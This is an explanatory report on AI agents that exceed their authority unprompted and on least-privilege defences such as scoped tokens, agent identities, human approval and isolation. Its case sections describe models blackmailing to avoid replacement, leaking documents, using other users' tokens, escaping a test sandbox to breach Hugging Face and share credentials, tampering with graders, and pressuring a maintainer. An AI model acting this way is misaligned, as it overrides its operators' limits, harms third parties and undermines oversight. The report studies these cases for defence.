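An AI agent can use a credential or enter a system without authorisation even when no outsider has influenced it. Defences against prompt injection don't cover these cases, because they limit what an outsider's text can make an agent do. AI developers reported several such cases in 2026, some from tests and some from everyday work.

There are two main explanations for why a model exceeds its authority unprompted. The first is that it persists too far with an assigned task. It lacks a permission it needs and works around the obstacle when it should stop and ask. The second is that it pursues a goal opposed to the organisation's, such as preventing its own replacement. A "goal" here means an outcome that the model's actions consistently favour, whether or not the model wants anything.

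A persistent agent and an agent with an opposed goal could expose the same files, but they call for different safeguards. The persistent agent should cause less trouble if the company gives it the access its task needs and an easy way to report that it is stuck. The agent with an opposed goal could misuse any access it had, and might behave well only when someone was likely to notice.

### How to tell the explanations apart

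*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves correctly in tests but whose training gave it a goal its developers did not intend. The survey compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the company's aims. It says no test before deployment can detect one, but this follows from the definition and isn't evidence that such agents exist.

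Several observations can help to separate the two explanations.

| What to check | Expected from persistence | Expected from an opposed goal |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Mostly when something blocks the task | Also when the agent could finish the task normally |
| What the agent does with the access | Completes the task | Does something the task doesn't need, or that works against it |
| What happens if someone supplies the missing permission | The behaviour stops | The behaviour may continue |
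| Whether the agent hides it | Only if disclosure would make the task fail | Whenever disclosure would threaten the goal |

Concealment alone doesn't show why an agent exceeded its authority, because it may hide a shortcut just to get a good score. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also consider what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed when they altered the scenario. They read the model's written reasoning too, but cautiously, because it may not reflect what produced the action.

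The strongest evidence comes from altering the scenario. In one experiment, models had to label 18 records in which another model had refused an operator's instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt explained that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt linked that consequence to the opposite label instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The records and correct answers were the same in both cases, so a misunderstanding of the task can't explain the difference.

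The experiment didn't involve unauthorised access, and Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as justified, such as refusals to help with mass surveillance. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary office work. But the method would also suit tests of unauthorised access. Researchers could give an agent the same blocked task several times, changing only what its success would lead to, and see whether it still bypasses the block.

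### The experiments of June 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read internal mail and act on it. In the best-known scenario, the emails indicated that the company was about to shut the model down and revealed an executive's affair. In one run described by the Jerusalem Post, the model threatened to expose the affair. Misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted.

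Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates for five of the models: 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Another scenario, involving a military contractor with sensitive defence blueprints, tested whether models would leak documents. VentureBeat reports that all 16 models leaked confidential material at least some of the time. Leak rates varied far more than blackmail rates. According to the research institute LawAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%.

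The simulated companies had given the models the mail and the documents, so only the use they made of the data was unauthorised.

The main criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, points out that the models had only two options. Anthropic itself described one scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, as "extremely contrived".

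This criticism limits what the percentages can show. The chance that an agent leaks documents in real use is

Pr(leak) = Pr(situation) × Pr(leak | situation)

summed over the situations that might lead to a leak. The experiments estimated only the last term, for situations that Anthropic had designed to leave few harmless ways out. Nobody measured how often a real agent reads, in the same mailbox, that it faces replacement and that the person responsible has a secret. If this happened in one session in a million, a 96% blackmail rate would produce about one case in a million sessions.

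The leaks are also weaker evidence of an opposed goal than they first appear. According to VentureBeat, the models leaked when doing so fitted their "programmed goals", which the researchers had put in the instructions. A model that leaks blueprints to serve an assigned goal is partly persisting with its task. Blackmail to avoid replacement fits an opposed goal better, although a model could also resist replacement because it can't finish its assignment once it is shut down.

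### Later models in the same and similar tests

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic now attributes the earlier models' blackmail mainly to gaps in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not show models using tools.

A model could get a perfect score because it had read about the test. This is unlikely for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic published the scenarios after completing the model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Later models may well have seen the scenarios.

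Training can improve a test result without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. In a separate experiment, training on examples of a model resisting temptation cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while training on versions that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to 3%. Anthropic still acknowledges that its audits can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

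Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for new failures in the summer of 2026. In one simulation, the project lead at an AI laboratory had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models all interfered in some runs, from 2 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Opus 4.6, but always openly.

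These agents could have run the experiment as instructed or refused to take part, so persistence doesn't explain their behaviour well.

In another of the simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran as an agent on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In one run, it found the evidence and, unprompted, sent details from the founder's files to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned investors not to rely on his figures. Lynch and colleagues accept that the motive was ethical, but argue that the agent should have done no more than refuse to help, since it could have been wrong about the fraud. In other runs, GPT-5.5 helped the founder conceal the payment.

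The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the models. They had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them using particular models, so a low rate may mean only that the scenario didn't suit that model. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that never interferes secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

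### Borrowed tokens in everyday work

The clearest reports from real work come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Employees used versions of the model before its release, mostly for ordinary programming.

In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it. According to the system card, the model was aware that the token belonged to another user.

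In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for this. On the computer it was running on, it found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service. It used the token to post questions to an automated assistant in a public channel under the name of the model's user. The user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, though presumably not so that it could post as them.

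In both cases, the model seems to have been persisting with a blocked task. In Anthropic's account, it used the token only to get past the obstacle. It also posted the Slack message openly, where colleagues could read it.

Written prohibitions did not always stop the model either. It turned on a setting whose name warned that anyone misusing it would be fired, so that it could use a feature of an internal tool for something the tool's makers hadn't intended.

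Anthropic had an older model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during this internal programming work and found occasional similar incidents but nothing more serious. Anthropic changed its coding product to reduce the problem and found that better instructions helped there, but not when the model operated a computer through its screen. In that setting, the model sometimes got around an impossible task by, for example, making up an email.

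Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of its system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 100 per million responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than two per million. If each task takes 50 responses, the model could circumvent restrictions in up to one in 200 tasks. These figures include only the cases that the monitoring caught. They also don't show whether the problem became rarer, because Anthropic described the Opus 4.6 incidents only as occasional.

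In a separate risk report, Anthropic says it does not believe Mythos Preview has "dangerous coherent goals". Anthropic did see the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions in rare cases tried to cover this up. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has published enough embarrassing detail to make the account fairly credible.

The behaviour continued into the autumn. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises a report that Anthropic released on 9 October 2026. While working for an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 noticed that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used one to query the agency's database directly and obtained public data that the agency charges for. In a test, the same model took tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used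 them similarly. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in the report as persistence. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the company's view that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The Australian case that Help Net Security mentioned earlier in the year seems to belong with these. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, and a government statistics portal is an obvious place to look for that data. This suggests persistence, but the outline of the case doesn't rule out other causes, such as a mistaken belief that the data was open to everyone.

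### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

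The agents were supposed to have no internet access. From 8 July, some of them reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain further access. Agents working on separate tasks also used the package service as a message board to share credentials and methods.

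Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets.

The agents got into OpenAI's systems too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In another test, agents found an encrypted signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage, along with the means to decrypt it. They used the key to make themselves a new administrator credential. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

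OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and had worked out that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI points to three contributing causes:

- **Tasks with no known solution.** No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, they came up there about 47 times as often as the others.
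- **Long working times.** The longer an agent could keep reasoning, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and join the message board.
- **Rewards during training.** Some agents had gained unintended access during training and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely later. One had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to reach the original and copied it.

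The figures on unsolved tasks are good evidence for persistence, because agents with an opposed goal would have no obvious reason to concentrate on the tasks they couldn't solve. The figures come from OpenAI's own analysis, though the company also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour.

Two findings aren't fully explained by agents being overeager to finish their tasks. Some agents tried to tamper with their records so that the automated grader wouldn't notice the cheating, although OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent that posted credentials for others to use was also doing more than its own task required. OpenAI thinks this sharing grew out of training in which models learned to work in teams. Even if OpenAI is right, Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion as it would have from agents with a hostile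 goal.

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its stored copies. It removed the package service from its research environment, put high-risk agents in more strongly isolated virtual machines, and added a second, independent layer of network restrictions. It is also changing its training to discourage unauthorised access and expanding the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff had noticed some of the earlier activity but did not recognise how serious it was.

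### Models that were told they were in a simulation

The incident led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that three of its models had also broken into real systems, though for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

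The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes how the models responded to signs that they were not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took login credentials and several hundred lines of the company's data. In all four runs, its reasoning identified the system as real, but in two of them it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that a step it was considering was "NOT okay", then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. Only the third model, an internal research version, stopped on its own.

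A mistaken belief about what was allowed explains only part of this behaviour, because Opus 4.7 also continued in the two runs where it didn't reason that the real company was part of the test. None of the models looked for a way out of the test, since the connection was already open, and they attacked systems because Anthropic had asked them to attack something. Anthropic notes that the models had their usual safety training but not the additional software that detects misuse of its public products. Its test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

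The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search raised the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks an attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

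### How far the tests resemble an office

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an office assistant isn't asked to hack anything, normally runs with its maker's safeguards on, and has less time to keep trying. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and control software from its commercial coding product could cut attacks on systems outside the test by more than 99%. That should reassure customers who use the product as supplied, but a company that builds its own agent on the same model has to provide its own instructions and controls, which may not work as well.

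Some of the evidence comes from tasks much closer to office work. On 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into the package service to reach them, and failed. An employee could create the same situation by asking an agent to work from a shared folder and forgetting to give the agent access.

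Agents in real use have also put pressure on people. Lynch and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running personal agents, submitted a change to a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The coercion was similar to that in the blackmail test, except that this agent was trying to get its work accepted rather than avoid being shut down.

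An office is in some ways riskier than a test environment. Anthropic could keep customer data away from its test machines, but an office agent is useful because it can reach the company's files. Offices also tend to have more forgotten credentials, and missing permissions and broken links are routine. The Opus 4.6 token cases required only a blocked task, a token the model could access, and a service that accepted it. A company can remove the token without first establishing why the agent would use it.

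## Identity and least privilege for agents

Even after a company removes stray tokens, its agents still have the access it gave them deliberately. Least privilege limits an account to the access its current task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Companies have long tried to apply this rule to staff and ordinary programs. It is harder to apply to an agent that logs in as the employee it works for, because the company's systems then can't give the agent and the employee different permissions.

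### Why an agent needs its own identity

An agent that uses an employee's login has the employee's full access, and its actions are logged as the employee's. The security team can't shut it out without locking out the employee. If the agent has its own account and credentials, the company can give it only some of the employee's permissions and revoke them without affecting the employee's access.

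Each agent should still be linked to the user it acts for, as Booth and colleagues propose, so that somebody remains accountable for what it does. They leave open whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. A lasting identity makes an agent's behaviour easier to follow over months. If the identity ends with the task, the company doesn't have to remember to remove its permissions, which suits agents that start dozens of short-lived helpers.

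Several organisations, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, told a NIST inquiry into agent security that agents should have separate identities, limited permissions and access that can be revoked at machine speed (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). Okta sells identity software, so its support for separate identities is partly commercial.

### How an employee passes on authority

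Suppose Maya, a purchasing manager, wants an agent to compare what 120 supplier contracts say about late deliveries. She can pass on part of her authority without giving the agent her password:

1. Maya signs in to the company's identity service and approves a request for the agent to read these contracts for the next hour.
2. The agent's controlling program proves its own identity to the same service.
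3. The service issues a signed token that names Maya as the person who gave the authority and the agent as the program using it. The token also states the resource (the 120 contracts), the action (read) and the time at which it expires.
4. The controlling program attaches the token to each request it sends to the archive.
5. The archive checks the signature and the expiry time, and whether this request is within the token's limits. It also checks that Maya and the agent both still have permission. Only then does it have the contract decrypted.

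Write *U* for everything Maya may do, *A* for everything the company allows this agent to do for anyone, and *T* for what the token permits. The agent may do only what is in all three:

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

If the agent also works for the personnel department, its account may be allowed to read payroll files. Maya still can't read those files through the agent, because they aren't in *U*. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the computer checked only the compiler's permission, which corresponds to *A*.

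Many agents don't check whether each tool call is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools a model can use but don't, by default, authorise each call. A model allowed to use the file-reading tool can then read any file the tool can reach.

### What OAuth and SPIFFE contribute

OAuth provides the approval and the token. According to Booth and colleagues, it is the main way the Model Context Protocol authorises agents. An OAuth permission, called a scope, usually covers a type of action rather than the specific thing Maya asked for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, and a yes covers any amount to any recipient.

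An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token include details such as the amount of a payment. This works when somebody knows the details beforehand, but it doesn't help much with an instruction to pay a quarter of whatever the account balance turns out to be.

Applications also tend to request broad permissions. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 applications from Google's marketplace and found that Slack's add-on for Google Drive could see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although it only needed to create files or change how they were shared. The same problem affects "skills", packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, could take actions beyond the user's task.

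SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs (called workloads), helps with the second step of Maya's delegation. Software called SPIRE gathers evidence about a workload, such as which machine it runs on, and issues it a cryptographic identity. The agent can then prove which program it is without a stored password that somebody might copy.

SPIFFE doesn't establish who asked an agent to act or what the agent may read, so a company would use it together with OAuth. It also can't detect that an outsider's email has misdirected the agent, because the agent is still the genuine program.

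Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A company can make stolen tokens harder to use by tying each one to the agent's cryptographic identity, so that a thief would also need the agent's private key.

### Chains of agents

Maya's agent might give the German contracts to a second agent, which sends difficult passages to a third agent at a translation company. Each should receive no more authority than the agent before it. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are their permissions, the company wants

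*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃

In many designs, the model that decides what work to delegate to helper agents also proposes how much authority they get, and text the model has read can influence both choices. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a coding agent in which an ordinary program sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files. Helpers can get authority only within that limit, and text the agent reads later can't raise it.

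Chains of agents that cross company boundaries are harder to manage. The archive has to be able to trace the request back to Maya, so the token has to record every agent along the way, and each company has to trust the others' identity services. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first stage of their project.

Agents with narrow permissions can also have broad access when combined. One agent might read payroll files and write reports to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and sends mail to suppliers. Together they could leak salaries outside the company, though neither could do so alone. Parisel proposes that companies look for such combinations when designing their agents, since checking each agent separately would miss them.

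### Measuring access in document-hours

A company can roughly measure an agent's access by multiplying the number of documents it can open by the number of hours it can open them. In an invented example, Maya can open 40,000 documents and her task needs 120. A standing token lasts 720 hours, or 30 days.

| Token | Documents | Hours | Document-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Maya's access, standing | 40,000 | 720 | 28,800,000 |
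| The task's documents, standing | 120 | 720 | 86,400 |
| All of Maya's access, one hour | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| The task's documents, one hour | 120 | 1 | 120 |

The task token lasts 1/720 as long as the standing token and covers about 1/333 as many documents, so it gives 1/240,000 as much access.

This calculation makes the one-hour lifetime look more important than it would be in a fast theft. An agent copying 1,000 documents a minute could take all 40,000 in 40 minutes, so a one-hour limit alone would not protect any of them. The list would still limit the agent to 120 documents, however fast it copied.

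*CreepScope* (2026) separates whether a service authorised each call correctly from whether the agent kept its access longer than it needed. If Maya's agent finishes in ten minutes, every call may have been proper, but the token remains valid for another 50 minutes, which account for 100 of its 120 document-hours of access. The company could avoid this by cancelling the token when the task ends.

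Now suppose 15,000 of the 40,000 documents are in a legal archive with its own master key, and the company removes the agent's permission to decrypt with that key. The standing token still covers the legal documents, but the agent can no longer read them. Its access falls to 25,000 × 720 = 18 million document-hours.

With the task token, the agent finishes as before if none of the 120 contracts are in the legal archive. If 20 are, it can read only the other 100, and has to request access to those 20 or tell Maya that the comparison is incomplete. The restriction applies whatever token the agent presents, so it still works if someone issues an overly broad one by mistake. It doesn't remove legal archive passages already in a search index or the agent's saved notes.

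Document-hours give an hour of access to the canteen menu the same weight as an hour of access to the payroll. A company could instead give each document *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its sensitivity and add up *w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the number of hours for which the agent can open it. The company would have to choose the weights by judgement.

### Systems that work out permissions for each task

Few employees would list 120 documents by hand for every request. Researchers have built systems that work out an agent's permissions automatically. These systems differ in how precisely they can limit an agent.

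**MiniScope** chooses among the OAuth scopes that services already offer. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat a scope as broader, and more sensitive, if it allows more tool calls. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and an ordinary program finds the least costly set of scopes that covers them. In simplified form, let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the agent receives scope *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ⱼ be a cost that rises with the scope's breadth. The program minimises

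Σ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

on condition that at least one granted scope covers every planned call. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope they haven't already granted, and blocks calls outside the approved ones. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests invented by language models. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the narrowest permissions. Commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. It also revealed six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

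*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none narrower than the others. For example, an agent might be able to get a contract from either Maya's mailbox or a shared drive. The cost model picks one, but somebody has to decide whether mail or files are more sensitive.

MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more precisely than the scopes do. If a Slack scope lets an agent message anyone in the company, MiniScope doesn't stop it from messaging the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because asking about every recipient would wear users out.

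**Progent** can control the details of each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a list of rules for each task, such as permission to post to one named person on Slack. An ordinary program checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. In their main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in a particular email:

1. Progent at first allows only a search for that email.
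2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes rules that let the agent read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. These add permissions, so somebody has to approve them.
3. The agent finds the Slack name, and Progent limits posting to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
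4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model that writes the rules, it may propose allowing outgoing mail. That would add a permission, and the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether a change adds permissions. Changes that do need approval, so without it the agent's permissions can only shrink. In one test, only 6% of changes needed approval.

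On AgentDojo, 39.9% of prompt injection attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. When a person reviewed the rules in the AgentDojo test, no attack succeeded, but busy employees may review rules less carefully than people in a test.

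Shi and colleagues obtained their main figures with every added permission approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that the rule-writing model seldom proposed harmful permissions, but it doesn't show whether the approval step works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that malicious text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its rules, and automatic approval would let that happen. Progent also doesn't stop an attack that changes only the agent's written answer, and it can't yet control an agent that works by clicking on a screen.

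**Automated data permissions** would replace some of the user's approvals with predictions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations. They then built a model that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it made only high-confidence predictions. For users with no history, accuracy was 66.9%.

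An accuracy of 85.1% means about three wrong decisions in every 20. That may be tolerable for film recommendations, but not for medical records. Companies have a further problem because the study measured what people want to do with their own data. Maya might let an agent read a supplier's confidential prices even though her company's contract with that supplier forbids it. Her employer could use such predictions to show fewer prompts, but only within limits the employer has set.

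Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system that derives an agent's permissions from the wording of its task. Each service receives the user's request and determines which calls the agent should make to it. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a $100 payment to the right recipient but stops to ask about a payment of $101. The service that supplied the balance signs it, so the agent can't substitute another figure.

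In a test that its researchers built themselves, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. At the 95% confidence level, this result means PAuth could still miss up to about 0.5% of similar attacks. PAuth also needs every service to adopt it and to run a language model that translates requests correctly. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could ask for more than the user intended.

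The headline figures for these systems aren't comparable, because each paper measured something different. Counting blocked attacks is also not enough to judge a system, since one that refused every request would block every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends reporting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

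### Approval by a person

Products differ in how often they ask for approval. Zhu and colleagues describe a version of Claude that asked before every tool call and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which asked only before risky actions such as using the network. When users connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, they approved a fixed set of permissions once. Agents that people build themselves may never ask for approval.

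Frequent permission prompts soon become a burden. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope interrupted 18% to 60% of the user's requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Someone who gave an agent 50 requests a day would see 9 to 30 prompts. Sharma and colleagues expect people who face a stream of technical prompts to turn on automatic approval. In their test, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 at least five.

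People can still provide a useful check if the company asks for their approval less often and shows them something they can judge. One prompt that reads "Read 120 contracts in the supplier archive until 3 p.m." is easier to assess than 120 prompts with file names. An ordinary program, not the model, should write the prompt from the actual request, because an outsider who had misdirected the model could otherwise make a large export look routine.

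Some actions justify the attention of two people, and decrypting a large part of an archive is one of them. A company could arrange it as follows:

1. The agent's account can decrypt up to 120 documents an hour without further approval.
2. For more than that, the controlling program submits a request that states the archive, the number of documents, the reason and the end time.
3. Two employees approve it separately from their own accounts. Neither of them is the person the agent is working for.
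4. The key management service allows the extra decryption until the end time and then returns to the normal limit.

The limit has to apply to the total number of documents per hour, or the agent could split a large export into many small requests. At 120 documents an hour, copying 40,000 would take nearly 14 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The system that enforces the limit also has to detect each file decryption. A key management service can count files only if the storage system requests each file's data key from it separately.

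Both approvers should be people, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake. They should also know the archive well enough to question the request. Approval by two people adds little protection if they are tired and each assumes the other has read the request.

### Isolating the agent's computer and network

An agent with limited access to an archive may still find other files, saved logins and programs on the computer it runs on. To limit this, a company can run the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or in a container, which separates programs less strictly but starts faster.

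Isolation has to cover both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it reads, and one that can change any file may be able to switch off the network restrictions. OpenAI has described running Codex with network access off by default and file edits limited to its working folder.

For Maya's task, the company could start a virtual machine that holds none of her files or credentials. It would connect only to the archive, the model's provider and the company's credential broker. Afterwards, the company would delete the machine and any temporary copies of the contracts. Agents that work for different departments shouldn't share a machine, since one might be able to read another's tokens.

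Any permitted connection could let an agent or data out. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped through a service that supplied software packages, and EchoLeak used a permitted Microsoft service to forward data. Before allowing a connection, the company therefore has to check whether the service could pass data on to somebody else. Isolation also doesn't stop an agent with a mail tool from attaching a contract to an email, so the company needs rules on where data may flow.

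### Official guidance in late 2026

Government bodies and industry groups broadly agree that agents should have least privilege, but they have published much less on how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues' concept paper for NIST, open for comment from February to April 2026, consists mostly of questions, such as how to set the sensitivity of an answer that combines data from many sources, and whether the user may see the combination. It excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions about them, such as the simplest office assistants.

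The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the agency used to write "AI". By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and a collection of online resources, and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published a draft project description. After that, NIST hopes to produce a practical guide with working examples from its laboratories.

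OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends "least agency" as well as least privilege. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits how much it can do without a person. An agent that drafts email replies for an employee to send has less agency than one that sends them itself, even if both can read the same mailbox. A company can apply least agency before it sets any permissions, by asking whether the task needs an agent at all.

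Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. Researchers, AI developers and government bodies who met in Singapore in May 2026 included least privilege among ten principles for managing agents. They also identified groups of interacting agents as a problem that still needs research. These are all recommendations, so ignoring them isn't in itself illegal, but data protection rules may still apply to the files a company's agents read.

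### When nobody knows what the agent will need

Least privilege seems to require a company to know what access a task needs before it starts. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Maya knows she wants to compare contracts, but she may not know which 120 of the 40,000 documents are relevant. A contract may also refer to an amendment in another archive.

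A company can start with narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. For example, a search service with wider access could give the agent a list of titles, and Maya could approve the contracts she wants it to read. The titles may be confidential, but they reveal far less than 40,000 full documents. If the agent finds a reference to an amendment, it can request that one document.

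When an agent asks for more access, its reason will often come from text it has just read, which an outsider may have written. The approver has to judge whether the new access makes sense for the original task. This is fairly easy when the request is for an amendment to a contract, but much harder when it is for an unfamiliar tool with a plausible name.

A company that narrows its agents' permissions without giving them a way to request more may encourage them to look for a way around the limits. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used other people's tokens when it lacked the access it needed. The refusal message should explain how to request access, and somebody has to answer promptly.

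Some tasks need broad access. An investigator looking for fraud may need an agent to search all 40,000 documents, because any of them could be relevant. The company can then make the access read-only, give the agent no way to send data out, and have the investigator take the findings out by hand. If the access lasts one eight-hour day, it comes to 320,000 document-hours, one-ninetieth of what the standing token would give.

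## Logging, detection and revocation

An investigator's agent with a day's access to 40,000 documents could open any of them, and its permissions don't show which ones it opened. To find out, the company needs a log, a record its systems write as events happen. It also needs a way to detect harmful actions among ordinary ones and a way to revoke the agent's access quickly.

### What the log should contain

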